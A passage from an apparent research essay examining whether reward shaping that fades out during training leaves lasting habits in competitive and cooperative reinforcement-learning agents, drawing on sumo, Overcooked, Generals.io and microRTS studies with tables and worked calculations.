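The proof is short. Suppose one pair of sumo wrestlers has reached an equilibrium in which they fight from the centre, with policies C and C′, and another pair an equilibrium at the rim, with policies R and R′. Leave out draws, and write u(C, R′) for the first wrestler's average score when C meets R′. The second wrestler wants this number to be low. Then

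u(C, R′) ≥ u(C, C′) ≥ u(R, C′) ≥ u(R, R′) ≥ u(C, R′)

The first step holds because C′ is the best reply to C, so replacing it with R′ cannot lower the first wrestler's score. The second holds because C is the best reply to C′. The other two steps repeat the argument for the rim pair. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four scores are equal. The scores are not all equal in the stag hunt, where a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter gets 0 instead of 4.

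If shaping had left one group of wrestlers in the centre and the other at the rim, and both groups had reached equilibrium, the difference would be a lasting bias that did not worsen either group's results against perfect play. *Which Nash Equilibrium?* (Leal, 2026) shows that such differences arise between standard learning methods. The study used 180 randomly generated games and six small zero-sum games with known sets of equilibria, including Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with three cards.

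R-NaD, which holds the policy near a reference policy and periodically moves the reference, tended to find the most random equilibrium. CFR+, which averages its policies over training, usually found a less random one. In one game, players at equilibrium can choose a safe action with any probability. R-NaD chose it 35% of the time and CFR+ about 17%. Running CFR+ a hundred times longer moved it slightly further from R-NaD's result. In the randomly generated games where both methods converged, R-NaD always found the most random equilibrium, and CFR+ found a less random one in 94% of them.

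The most relevant test for shaping changed only R-NaD's starting point. Leal biased the initial reference policy in Kuhn poker towards or away from betting. Depending on this bias, the final policy bluffed between 8% and 18% of the time, and its exploitability was zero in every case. The test used no shaping reward, but a policy inherited from a shaped phase would be a biased starting point of the same kind. A learner can therefore reach an equilibrium in a zero-sum game and still have a policy that depends on its training history.

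### Where interchangeability ends

Equilibria can score differently against flawed opponents. Leal tested the R-NaD and CFR+ policies against opponents that folded or called too often, or made similar errors in the other games. The largest gap between the two policies was 0.018 points per game in Kuhn poker and under 0.008 in the others. These gaps are small, although the one in Kuhn poker is about a third of the 0.056 points that the first player loses on average under perfect play. The more random policy did at least as well against every flawed opponent in Kuhn poker, but neither policy was consistently better in the other games. All of these games are tiny, and the gaps could be larger in games where opponents have more ways to make mistakes.

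The theorem also needs exactly two players with opposed interests. Teammates face a coordination problem of their own, even if the two teams are perfectly opposed. Imagine sumo with two wrestlers on each side. Against a given pair of opponents, suppose a team wins 80% of bouts if both members charge, 60% if both hold the centre and 30% if only one charges. A team that shaping has taught to hold the centre wins 60%, and neither member can improve on that alone. This is a stag hunt inside a zero-sum game. (Teammates may also settle on different conventions that work equally well until they change partners.)

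A two-player game may not be zero-sum either. In sumo, the draw penalty gives both wrestlers a reason to avoid draws, so their expected rewards may differ from one equilibrium to another.

Finally, equilibria are interchangeable only for players that reach one. In Leal's tests, a method called multiplicative weights, which has nothing to hold it near a reference policy, kept cycling in several games, and more training didn't help. A simple game shows how an early bias can survive in such cycles. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the first wins if they match. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half of the time. If they choose heads with probabilities p and q and learn by multiplicative weights in very small steps, then

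p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)

never changes. Players that start at p = q = 0.5 stay there. If shaping ends with p at 0.9 and q at 0.5, then whenever q passes 0.5 again, p is back at either 0.9 or 0.1, however long they train. An opponent that knew the policy at such a moment could win 90% of games. An entropy bonus makes these swings die out, so in this game it would remove the trace of shaping that it might preserve, or make worse, in a stag hunt.

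## Old opponents and partner conventions as carriers of earlier shaping

The fourth premise of the argument against lasting bias is that the training opponents reflect the current reward. Even if a wrestler earns points only for winning and learns perfectly, the best way to win depends on its opponents. If some of those opponents date from the shaped phase, it is partly learning to beat wrestlers that were rewarded for standing upright near the middle of the ring.

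### The share of shaped-era opponents

Suppose shaping ends at iteration S and the trainer saves a copy of the wrestler at every iteration. At iteration v, it draws opponents evenly from iterations δv to v, a range of v − δv iterations. If δv is less than S, then S − δv of those iterations fall in the shaped phase, so

shaped share = (S − δv) / (v − δv)

The share reaches zero at iteration S/δ, when δv = S. In sumo, S = 500. With δ = 0.5, a wrestler at iteration 800 meets copies from iterations 400 to 800, and 100 of those 400 iterations, or 25%, are from the shaped phase. From iteration 1,000 the share is zero. With δ = 0, the share is 500/v, which is 10% at iteration 5,000 and never reaches zero.

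These figures include every copy from before iteration 500, even though the shaping weight was only 2% by iteration 490. If we count only copies made while the shaping weight was at least 50%, the share at iteration 5,000 is 5%.

Old opponents may also matter less than their share suggests, because easy wins provide little learning signal. Suppose 10% of a wrestler's opponents are from the shaped phase, and it beats them 99% of the time but beats the rest only half the time. By the p(1 − p) rule of thumb, the old opponents provide only about 0.4% of the learning signal. But if the wrestler lost the skill that beats them, it would start losing those bouts, and they would become informative again. A small share of old opponents can therefore be enough to maintain a skill.

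### When an outdated defence still pays

Whether maintaining it is a good thing depends on the skill. Suppose shaped-era wrestlers have a characteristic move, such as a shove from the centre of the ring, that newer ones no longer use. A wrestler can guard against it or fight more openly, with these invented win rates:

| Style | Against shaped-era opponents | Against newer opponents |
|---|---|---|
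| Guarded | 70% | 45% |
| Open | 30% | 50% |

Guarding gains 40 points against the old opponents and loses 5 against the new ones, so it raises the average score as long as the shaped share is above one ninth. That holds until iteration 900 with δ = 0.5 and until iteration 4,500 with δ = 0. With δ = 0, the guarded style is therefore the best reply to the pool for 4,000 iterations after shaping ends, even though it does worse against every recent opponent. The learner has found the optimum under the correct reward, but that optimum still depends on the shaped phase.

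These results also suggest why designers keep old opponents in the pool. A wrestler that has dropped its guard loses 70% of its matches against an outsider that uses the old shove, while one that keeps its guard wins at least 45% against either kind of opponent. The guard is a leftover that hurts its performance if the wrestler will only ever meet modern opponents, but it is probably worth having if the wrestler may meet anyone. In that case, a pool without opponents from the shaped phase would remove a useful defence.

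### Influence after the old copies are gone

Shaping still influences training after the opponent pool no longer contains copies from the shaped phase, because each opponent learned from earlier opponents. With δ = 0.5, a wrestler at iteration 1,200 meets copies from iteration 600 onwards. The copy from iteration 600 trained against copies from iterations 300 to 600, two thirds of which were from the shaped phase. If those bouts taught it to guard the centre, the wrestler at iteration 1,200 has to fight an opponent that guards the centre, although it never meets the wrestlers that made guarding necessary.

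A toy model gives an idea of how long this could last. Let every wrestler up to iteration 500 have a habit of strength 1, and let each later wrestler have the habit at half the average strength in its pool:

h(v) = ½ × (average of h from δv to v)

| Iteration | Shaped share, δ = 0 | Habit, δ = 0 | Shaped share, δ = 0.5 | Habit, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 63% | 0.40 | 25% | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.35 | 0% | 0.15 |
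| 2,000 | 25% | 0.25 | 0% | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 0.16 | 0% | 0.006 |

With δ = 0.5, the habit persists after the last opponent from the shaped period is gone, but then falls to about a quarter of its size each time the iteration number doubles. With δ = 0, it falls only as 1/√v, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many iterations.

The factor of one half is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The habit would never fade under either pool if wrestlers took on its full average strength, and it would vanish at iteration 501 if they took on none of it. Real wrestlers also keep their own parameters from the shaped phase, which can preserve the habit separately.

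This complicates the test of removing old copies from the pool. If shaped and unshaped runs still differ after the removal, the old copies may have caused the difference through newer opponents that learned from them.

### The opponent-sampling experiment in sumo

Bansal and colleagues tested how the age of the opponents affects the result. They trained humanoid and four-legged "ant" sumo agents with δ set to 1, 0.8, 0.5 or 0, then had the four agents of each body type fight each other. They averaged results over 30 saved versions, taken every 100 iterations after iteration 3,000, to avoid relying on one moment in training. Each comparison used 800 bouts. The table gives each agent's average results against the other three, and the remaining bouts were draws. The last column follows from the formula above.

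| δ | Humanoid: won / lost | Ant: won / lost | Shaped share during the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (newest only) | 25% / 53% | 34% / 41% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 40% / 40% | 36% / 42% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 63% / 17% | 36% / 41% | 0% |
| 0 (whole history) | 35% / 54% | 50% / 32% | 17%, falling to about 8% |

For the humanoid, a pool covering the more recent half of training was clearly best. For the ant, the whole history was best and the other three settings were nearly equal. Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps.

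The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shaped-era opponents. The δ = 0 humanoid agent still met them and lost to the δ = 0.5 agent 73% of the time, but all the agents had the same shaping reward, annealed over the same 500 iterations, and a lower δ adds every kind of old opponent at once. At iteration 3,000, the δ = 0 pool is 17% shaped-era copies and 33% copies from iterations 500 to 1,500, which are old but trained on the outcome alone, while the δ = 0.5 pool contains neither. Shaped-era opponents are evidently not always harmful, since the ant agent that met them throughout did best. Something other than the shaped share must also matter, because the three settings with no shaped-era opponents left still differed widely for the humanoid.

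A small change to the design would isolate the effect. One group would draw opponents from the whole history and the other only from iteration 500 onwards, with everything else the same. Each group would need several runs, because the 30 versions of one agent share a single training history.

Bansal and colleagues also found that very long training made agents overfit to their particular opponents, so they did worse against agents trained from other seeds. To counter this, they trained three policies together, each against current and past versions of all three. This helped the humanoid considerably and made little difference to the ant. Training several policies together widens the range of styles in the pool, but if all three begin with the same shaping, it can't remove a habit they share.

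### OpenAI Five's pool

A trainer can also keep old opponents but use them sparingly. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In training, OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Each time the current version beat an older one, that older version became less likely to be chosen as an opponent again.

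Even without that last rule, the early versions would have little effect. If they made up 10% of the history and the trainer drew evenly from it, they would appear in only 2% of games, well below the one-ninth threshold in the wrestling example. Giving beaten versions less weight lowers that share further for weak opponents. An old version that can still win stays in use longer, which is sensible because its style is still a threat.

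This pool therefore encourages outdated defences less than an even draw from the whole history would, but it also gives the agent less practice against styles that might return. The project can't show what such a pool does after annealing, because the reward kept its extra terms for events such as collecting resources and characters dying. Berner and colleagues also did not test every design choice separately, given the cost of each experiment.

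### Partners that share a habit

In a cooperative game, a habit can survive even without old copies of the policy. The standard test game is Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve the soup, usually for 20 points. One common shaping scheme gives a cook 3 points for a useful placement in the pot, 3 for picking up a dish and 5 for picking up a finished soup.

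Suppose the shaping leads one cook to fetch the dishes and the other to carry the onions. When the shaping ends, each role is still the best reply to the other, much as in the stag hunt. The cooks have formed a convention, and they lose no reward by keeping it if the opposite division of labour works equally well. They do lose reward when a cook meets a partner from another run and both go for the dishes. Clearing the pool wouldn't help, because the current partner follows the convention too.

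Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, call this problem convention overfitting. In one of their kitchens, the cooks could make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes were further away. Agents trained by standard methods learned with a pool of partners that had all settled on onions. With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, these agents scored between 16 and 23 points because they kept spoiling the soup with onions. An agent trained with partners with varied preferences scored 278.

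This shows how much a convention can matter, but it isn't evidence of a bias from shaping, because onion soup was the better choice under the game's own reward. The final agent's shaping weight in this kitchen also fell only to 0.5, so the shaping never ended.

In the other kitchens, the shaping weight did fall to zero, but over all 100 million steps of the final agent's training, so the agent had no time to change its habits on the sparse reward alone. This is a much weaker form of annealing than in sumo, where most of the training came after shaping.

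Partner pools can also preserve policies learned under heavy shaping. For the standard methods, Yu and colleagues trained 12 partners and kept three copies of each, from the start, middle and end of training. The early copies stand in for less skilled humans. If the shaping weight fell steadily over a partner's training, it stayed at or above one half until the middle copy was saved. These middle copies make up a third of the pool, and because the pool is fixed, their share doesn't shrink as the final agent trains. The partners' schedule is uncertain because the paper's main text gives 100 million steps per policy, but its settings for the partner stage list 10 million steps and a shaping horizon of 100 million. With a linear decline, those partner-stage settings would leave the weight at 0.9 even for the final copies.

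### How often partners fail without any difference in shaping

To attribute a failure between partners to shaping, we need to know how often partners fail when their shaping was the same. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents per kitchen that differed only in their random seeds. The settings list a shaping horizon of 5 million steps in a run of 10 million, which would leave only the sparse reward for the second half of training. They then paired each agent with a copy of itself and with the other nine. They also trained a second set of agents that started episodes in situations collected from mixed pairings but still played only with themselves.

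| Kitchen | With itself | With other seeds | With other seeds, after varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In three of these kitchens, many partnerships failed when the agents differed only in their random seed. Much of the problem was that the agents had never been in the situations an unfamiliar partner created, such as a plate left on an unusual counter, rather than that their conventions clashed. Starting training from more varied situations fixed most of the problem, without training different agents together.

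Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens where conventions are harder to avoid. In one of them, only one cook can see which soup to make. It can press a button that shows its partner the recipe, which carries a small penalty, or avoid the penalty by using a private signal, such as placing a particular ingredient on the counter. Agents scored 154 when paired with themselves and −55 when paired with agents from other seeds, since wrong deliveries lose points. Varied starts raised the score with other seeds only to −17, because a partner that learned a different signal can't interpret this one, however many kitchens it has seen.

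Agents with different shaping histories may work badly together for at least three reasons: ordinary variation between seeds, unfamiliar situations and incompatible conventions. Shaping may influence the last two, but a low score alone doesn't show that it did.

### Annealed shaping against none

*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) compares shaped and unshaped versions of two training methods, HSP and MEP. Both methods first create a varied group of partners and then train one agent to work with all of them. HSP gives the partners hidden preferences, while MEP rewards the group for behaving in varied ways. The paper describes gradually annealing shaping rewards to zero as the common practice in Overcooked. The unshaped versions used only the sparse reward throughout. The table gives the average score with unfamiliar partners over three seeds.

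| Kitchen | HSP shaped | HSP sparse only | MEP shaped | MEP sparse only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 41.1 | 10.2 | 40.3 | 4.6 |
| Same, several recipes | 29.4 | −1.9 | 16.6 | 5.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 21.4 | 8.3 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Bothway Coordination | 55.0 | 41.8 | 22.8 | 13.1 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 134.0 | 130.9 | 127.4 | 133.5 |

Shaping helped in most of the kitchens, often by a large factor. But where the unshaped agents scored close to zero, they had probably not learned to make soup reliably. As with wrestlers that can't stand, we can't learn much about what shaping leaves behind by comparing them with shaped agents.

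Asymmetric Advantages is the most useful case, because all four versions learned to play well there. The shaped and unshaped versions' scores differ by 3 points for HSP and 6 for MEP, in opposite directions, which is about the variation expected between seeds. If shaping left a bias there, it didn't noticeably affect how well the agents worked with strangers. But the cooks in that kitchen can work largely independently, so a convention would do little harm. The scores also can't show whether the shaped and unshaped agents behaved alike.

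### Partners with different shaping

*Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (Powell, Yu and Tokekar, 2026) is the study closest to the question. Its premise is that agents from different developers may share a sparse objective but have different shaping. The shaping had six terms, including rewards for placing ingredients, picking up dishes and being near a pot, each with a weight from 0 to 10. The researchers picked ten sets of weights, trained an agent with each, and combined the agents into an ensemble that chose its action by vote. The baseline was an ensemble of ten agents that all had the same shaping. Both kinds of ensemble played with partners whose shaping weights were random and unknown to the ensembles.

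The weights were chosen at random, spread evenly over the possible range, proposed by a language model, or proposed by a small network that predicted which weights would score well. The table gives the sparse reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Same shaping | Random | Even spread | Language model | Predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 67.4 | 85.6 | 131.4 | 104.1 | 123.2 |
| Random0_Medium | 36.2 | 49.3 | 58.7 | 47.1 | 59.3 |
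| Unident_S | 35.8 | 54.2 | 69.7 | 72.5 | 78.5 |

All four methods scored above the baseline ensemble, with gains of 27% to 119%. The two best, even spread and predicted best, gained 62% to 119%. The baseline also used voting, so voting doesn't explain the gains.

Powell and colleagues write the reward as the sparse reward plus a weighted sum with fixed weights, and they never mention annealing. They used the code and default settings of *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners, so a default schedule may have reduced the shaping without the paper describing it. If the shaping ended well before training did, the gains would suggest that the partners still behaved according to their old rewards. But if the shaping was permanent, a partner that keeps fetching dishes may just be collecting its current reward. The study therefore supports the claim that training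 with varied shaping helps an agent work with partners whose shaping varies, but it doesn't show that the differences between those partners outlast the shaping.

Even if annealing were confirmed, the gains could have other explanations. Some sets of weights may produce agents that cook better than the baseline's set does, and the prediction method searched for such sets. Ten varied agents may also cope better with any unfamiliar partner, whatever made that partner unusual.

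A direct test would train two groups of agents with different shaping, anneal both to zero halfway through, and compare scores for pairings within and across groups. All pairings would combine different seeds, so a lower score across groups would point to the shaping. In Gessler and colleagues' results for Coordination Ring, scores with other seeds had a standard deviation of 72 points. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a 30-point difference would take about 90 independent pairings of each kind. Ten agents give 90 ordered pairings, but these share agents and aren't independent, so each group would need more than ten agents. Repeating the test with varied starts would help show whether a lower score came from clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations.

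## Game-playing agents trained with annealed, permanent and no shaping

The sumo wrestlers in the running example come from an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who trained some agents with shaping that faded to zero and others with permanent shaping, then had them play each other. The annealed agents won clearly, which is good evidence against leaving this kind of shaping on. But the two groups finished training on different rewards, so the result can't show whether annealed shaping leaves a lasting bias.

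### The 2017 experiment

Bansal and colleagues built four two-player games for simulated bodies. Some used the humanoid and some a four-legged "ant".

| Game | Outcome reward | Main shaping terms |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | +1000 for crossing to the far side first, −1000 for the other player; −1000 each if neither arrives | Forward speed, standing, closeness to the goal |
| You Shall Not Pass | Runner: +1000 for getting past, otherwise −1000. Blocker: +1000 for stopping the runner and ending on its feet, 0 for stopping it and ending on the ground, −1000 for failing | Runner: as in Run to Goal. Blocker: standing, runner's distance from the goal |
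| Sumo | +1000 for a win, −1000 for a loss, −1000 each for a draw | Standing, closeness to the centre |
| Kick and Defend | +1000 for a win, −1000 for a loss; up to +1000 in bonuses for the defender | Kicker: forward speed, standing, closeness to the ball, the ball's closeness to the goal. Defender: standing in front of the goal, the ball's distance from it |

The shaping also included small penalties for effort and impact. Bansal and colleagues adapted the terms from earlier work on walking robots and did not tune their weights. The shaping faded over 500 iterations in three of the games and 1,000 iterations in Kick and Defend. Each iteration used 409,600 time steps, so even the shorter schedule covered about 205 million steps. The learners had no entropy bonus, so nothing in the reward encouraged them to retry actions they had learned to avoid.

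The permanently shaped agents received the full shaping and outcome rewards throughout training. They played the annealed agents in 800-game matches at various points in training, in sumo and in Kick and Defend. The annealed agents won by a clear margin, whether they were kicking or defending.

The permanently shaped wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. The defender learned to stay on its feet but not to defend. The kicker carried the ball to the goal instead of kicking it, which an annealed defender could easily stop. This fits the kicker's shaping reward, which it received for being close to the ball and would partly lose by kicking the ball away.

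### How much the shaping was worth

A rough calculation shows why the wrestlers did so little wrestling. Assume that a bout lasts 500 steps. At +5 per step, standing throughout earns 2500 points, while winning instead of losing is worth 2000. With shaping weight a, standing is worth more than the outcome if

2500·a > 2000·(1 − a)

which holds until a falls to about 0.44. With T = 500, that happens around iteration 278.

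Discounting makes the shaping weigh more, because the standing reward arrives from the first step and the outcome only at the end. With γ = 0.995, the two amounts, seen from the start of the bout, are

standing: 5 × (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.995) ≈ 918

outcome: 2000 × 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 163

The reward for standing now outweighs the reward for the outcome until *a* falls to about 0.15, around iteration 425. In the earlier example of the cautious and bold wrestlers, the outcome began to outweigh standing at iteration 56, but the longer bout lasted only 100 steps and the example ignored discounting.

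The permanently shaped agents received both rewards at full weight throughout training. This is the same ratio as a = 0.5, which is above both thresholds. Standing then matters more than the outcome until the last 219 steps of a bout, so a wrestler that learned to stand and did little else was responding sensibly to its reward.

The calculation exaggerates the conflict, since a wrestler usually has to stand to win. It also leaves out the other shaping terms, and real bouts may be shorter. But it suggests that annealed wrestlers trained for most of the 500 iterations on a reward that gave the most weight to staying upright, and then had to learn to take risks.

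### What the matches leave open

The annealed wrestlers evidently did learn to attack, at least well enough to beat permanently shaped opponents, which never had to. This limits how large a lasting bias could be, because an annealed wrestler that still behaved exactly like a permanently shaped one would have performed equally well. A smaller bias would not show up in these results, since a wrestler that failed to attack in a tenth of the situations where it should would still beat one that hardly attacked at all.

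A better opponent for the annealed agents would be one trained without shaping, but such agents don't learn to win at humanoid sumo. The argument that the behaviours came mostly from competition can't replace this comparison. Even if competition produced the kicking, ducking and tackling, which the shaping never rewarded, the shaping could still have left the agents too upright or too likely to stay near the centre.

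The researchers also tested standing, the skill that the shaping had rewarded, by putting a trained sumo wrestler in a simulated wind with no opponent. In the weakest wind it stayed up for 372 steps on average, compared with 179 for an agent trained only to walk. In the strongest wind the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler still stood well long after the standing bonus had gone, but this isn't evidence of a bias, because any wrestler needs to stand to win.

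In two of the games, some agents were never rewarded for the outcome alone. The defender kept its bonuses for touching the ball and staying up, which Bansal and colleagues added because they made the defending look more realistic. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass earned 1000 more points if it ended the game on its feet. If these agents seem to put too much effort into staying upright, their final reward is enough to explain it. In sumo and Run to Goal no such bonus remained, although the penalty for draws still pushed both players to take risks. Sumo is therefore the better place to look for a lasting bias.

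Some designers hope that temporary shaping will have a lasting effect. Huang and colleagues trained simulated ants, bugs and spiders, and in their race game a spider trained without a warm-up could learn to jump over its opponent. They wanted physical contests, so they used about 100 rounds of warm-up training to teach the agents to move forward close to the ground, expecting this to keep the agents from settling on jumping later. Such an effect would be an intended lasting bias. However, they do not report how often agents jumped with and without the warm-up, and in the race the remaining shaping reached zero only when training ended.

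### Attacks on the published agents

If annealing had left harmful biases in the 2017 agents, an opponent might learn to exploit those biases. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released. They froze each victim and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The attacker's reward depended only on the result of the game.

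In You Shall Not Pass, the attacking blocker never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions. The runner failed to get past it in 86% of games, compared with 47% against the normal blocker. The standing bonus in the shaping reward trained blockers to stay upright, so the runner may have failed so often because it had too little practice against opponents on the floor.

Two results count against this explanation. A lifeless blocker, which exerts no force, stopped the runner less than 1% of the time, so the runner could deal with an ordinary body on the ground. The researchers then hid the attacker from the runner by replacing the attacker's observed position with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the same attacker, although it did worse than before against the normal blocker. The runner's shaping had rewarded speed, standing and closeness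 to the goal, none of which depends on what the opponent does. If a habit left over from these rewards had caused the losses, blinding the runner should not have prevented them. The weakness seems to lie in how the network reacts to unusual body positions in its opponent.

The sumo attack is harder to interpret. A wrestler that falls over loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88% of bouts, one victim fell over trying to tackle it. The attacker won only 62% and 45% of bouts against two other victims, less than the normal opponents did. All three victims were trained with the same method, so shaping alone can't explain why one was so much weaker.

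Shaping might still have contributed. It had rewarded the victims for being near the centre, where the attacker knelt, so the first victim may have been heading for the centre as much as for its opponent. Placing a kneeling opponent near the rim would test this. If the victim walked to the empty centre instead of straight to the opponent, that would be a possible trace of the old reward.

The attacker never received a reward for staying central, yet it also chose the centre. A preference for the centre can therefore come from winning and losing alone, so the test would need to compare wrestlers with different shaping histories.

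The same experiments suggest that an unshaped humanoid can learn to win if its opponent is already competent. Under the rules that Gleave and colleagues used, a wrestler wins when the other falls, even without contact, so an unshaped attacker can start winning before it has learned to wrestle. These attackers could serve as the missing unshaped control for sumo, but an imperfect one, because their frozen opponents had been trained with shaping and the attackers learned to exploit them, which is a different skill from wrestling well.

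When Gleave and colleagues trained a victim further against its attacker, the victim learned to cope, but the same attack method then found a new attacker that won by physically getting in its way. They also found that victims with the simpler ant body were much less vulnerable than humanoids. The ants were also trained with annealed shaping, so body complexity explains this difference better. A later study of attacks in these games, *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), reports win rates of up to 68% in You Shall Not Pass, while two of the attack methods in sumo mostly learned to force draws. Neither study varied the victims' shaping, so neither can rule it out as a cause.

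The released agents used in the attacks had trained for 680 to 1,360 million time steps, or about 1,660 to 3,320 iterations if their iterations were the size that Bansal and colleagues describe. A 500-iteration annealing schedule would then have taken 15–30% of training, and the longer one in Kick and Defend 30–60%, compared with the 10–15% that the researchers call typical. Some of the best-known annealed agents may therefore have had less time to adjust to the outcome reward than the typical figure suggests.

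### Permanent shaping and no shaping in Generals.io

Agents can learn the strategy game Generals.io without shaping, so it allows the comparison that humanoid sumo doesn't. The two studies of the game reach different conclusions about whether shaping is needed, and neither annealed the shaping reward.

In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, the potential rose with an agent's share of land, army and castles relative to its opponent. (Castles are strongholds that take 40 to 50 units to capture and then produce new units.) The agent with this shaping won 71.9% of games against the unshaped one, which attacked too much. Against a third policy, trained only to imitate human players, their results were much closer, with the shaped agent winning 73.6% of games and the unshaped one 68.8%. Much of the shaped agent's advantage over the unshaped one may therefore have come from its ability to punish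 reckless attacks.

Both agents started from that imitation policy, which learned from 16,320 games involving highly rated players, so neither was trained without outside guidance. Even the best agent in the study trained for only 36 hours on one GPU, against a pool of three earlier versions. A longer run or more varied opponents might have corrected the unshaped agent's recklessness. The margin of error of about 2 points also excludes variation between training runs.

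The later agent, by Straka and colleagues, used no shaping and no human games. It trained on the win/loss reward, at first with the starting bases close together, and became superhuman after seven days on four GPUs. It beat the strongest shaped agent from the earlier study in 22 of 23 games, losing one because of a connection failure. Permanent shaping was evidently unnecessary for strong play. But the new agent had a different network and far more computing power, so this match doesn't show that shaping made the older agent worse.

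Their comparison of four pairs of runs, described earlier, is more informative. The shaping potential depended on land and army, and the researchers set it to zero at the end of each game, as policy invariance requires. The shaped agents were behind on average for the first 1,500 iterations, then ahead in every pair between iterations 2,500 and 6,000. Their average lead fell from about 150 Elo points after 24 hours to about 90 after 48, when the best unshaped agent ranked above two of the four shaped ones.

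Because the shaping never ended, the shrinking lead suggests that permanent potential-based shaping mainly speeds up learning in this game, as the theorems give reason to hope. Straka and colleagues think the lead would narrow further with more training, but there isn't enough data yet to tell. With only four pairs, two of them level at the end, a 95% confidence interval for the average lead runs from about −80 to +270 points.

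Two details of the training could also affect the comparison. The bases moved apart only when an agent won at least 60% of its test games against random play, so shaping may have changed when an agent moved on to harder boards. The learning rate, by the study's formula, fell by more than half between iterations 5,000 and 10,000, so a lead could persist because both agents were learning more slowly.

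### Competition agents with fading shaping

RAISocketAI, which won the 2023 microRTS contest, is the clearest example of annealed shaping in a competition. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes how it was trained on a mix of three rewards. The first was a shaped reward for harvesting, building and fighting, adapted from the one Huang and colleagues used in Gym-μRTS. The other two were the match result and a running comparison of the value of both sides' units.

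| Training steps | Shaped reward | Win/loss | Unit value | Entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 90 million | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 150–180 million | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Last 60 million | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The weights changed linearly between these phases. At the end, 1% of the weight was still on unit value, so the final reward slightly favoured styles that kept more units alive.

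In other respects the design avoids problems described earlier. The agent estimated the value of each reward separately, so removing the shaped reward did not leave old shaping points in its estimate of winning. Each reward also had its own discount factor, 0.99 for the shaped one and 0.999 for the other two, so the win/loss reward kept a long horizon. However, Goodfriend halved the learning rate and cut the entropy weight to a tenth in the final phase. These changes make sense for refining a good policy, but they would also make an old habit harder to unlearn.

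After this first run, the agent beat CoacAI, the 2020 champion, in only 20% of games, so Goodfriend trained it further against past champions. One stage brought shaping back by raising the weight on unit value to 0.5 again before lowering it. Goodfriend also trained the map-specific versions with the shaped reward for another period, at a weight of up to 0.4. RAISocketAI's final behaviour therefore reflects several rounds of adding and removing shaping, and no control run measured the effect of any of them.

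Goodfriend later built a second agent without hand-made shaping. It first imitated a past champion and then trained on the win/loss reward alone. In a benchmark on eight maps, each agent won 88% of its games overall, but their results differed by map. On one map, RAISocketAI won 89% of its games against a simple program that attacks early, while the second agent lost all 20. Before its win/loss training, the second agent had won every game in that matchup. On the largest map, RAISocketAI won 25% of its games overall and the second agent won 48%.

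So two agents with the same average score can have quite different weaknesses. These differences can't be attributed to shaping, because the agents also had different networks and starting points, and only RAISocketAI had versions for particular maps. But equal average scores would be poor evidence that shaping had no lasting effect.

Goodfriend reports that the agent that won the first contest in Lux AI, another strategy game, also switched from shaped to win/loss rewards, and did so when it moved from small maps to larger ones. A habit left over from this training might therefore have come from the small maps instead of the shaping.

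More recent microRTS agents still use permanent shaping. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) trained two agents with 10 points for a win, −10 for a loss and extra points along the way, including 0.6 for each attack order on an enemy. About 33 such orders earn as much as the 20-point difference between winning and losing. Leenders and colleagues caution that this reward may not rank policies in the same order as win rate does. Against RAISocketAI, the strongest opponent they tested, their standard agent won 1% of decisive games and their agent that follows strategic commands won 34%. These results again appear to favor annealed over permanent shaping, but the agents also differed in their training opponents and networks, and each new agent came from a single run.

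In *Towards Better Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Exploration*, Baghi, Sjölund and colleagues (2025) tested two additional rewards in a football game where permanent shaping already rewarded passing and keeping the ball. Teams trained with a learned reward for useful actions kept possession more, while teams rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations attacked more. The reward for unfamiliar situations fades with experience, like the visit-based bonus described earlier, but it may not have reached zero, and the permanent shaping remained. The attacking style could therefore still have been a response to rewards the teams were still receiving.

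None of these projects varied the shaping and then trained every run on the same sparse reward. The reward-randomization study by Tang and colleagues, described earlier, comes closer, but it kept only the best candidates. Huang compared short and long periods of guidance from a shaped helper but did not establish how long the resulting habits last.

### An experiment that would isolate the residue

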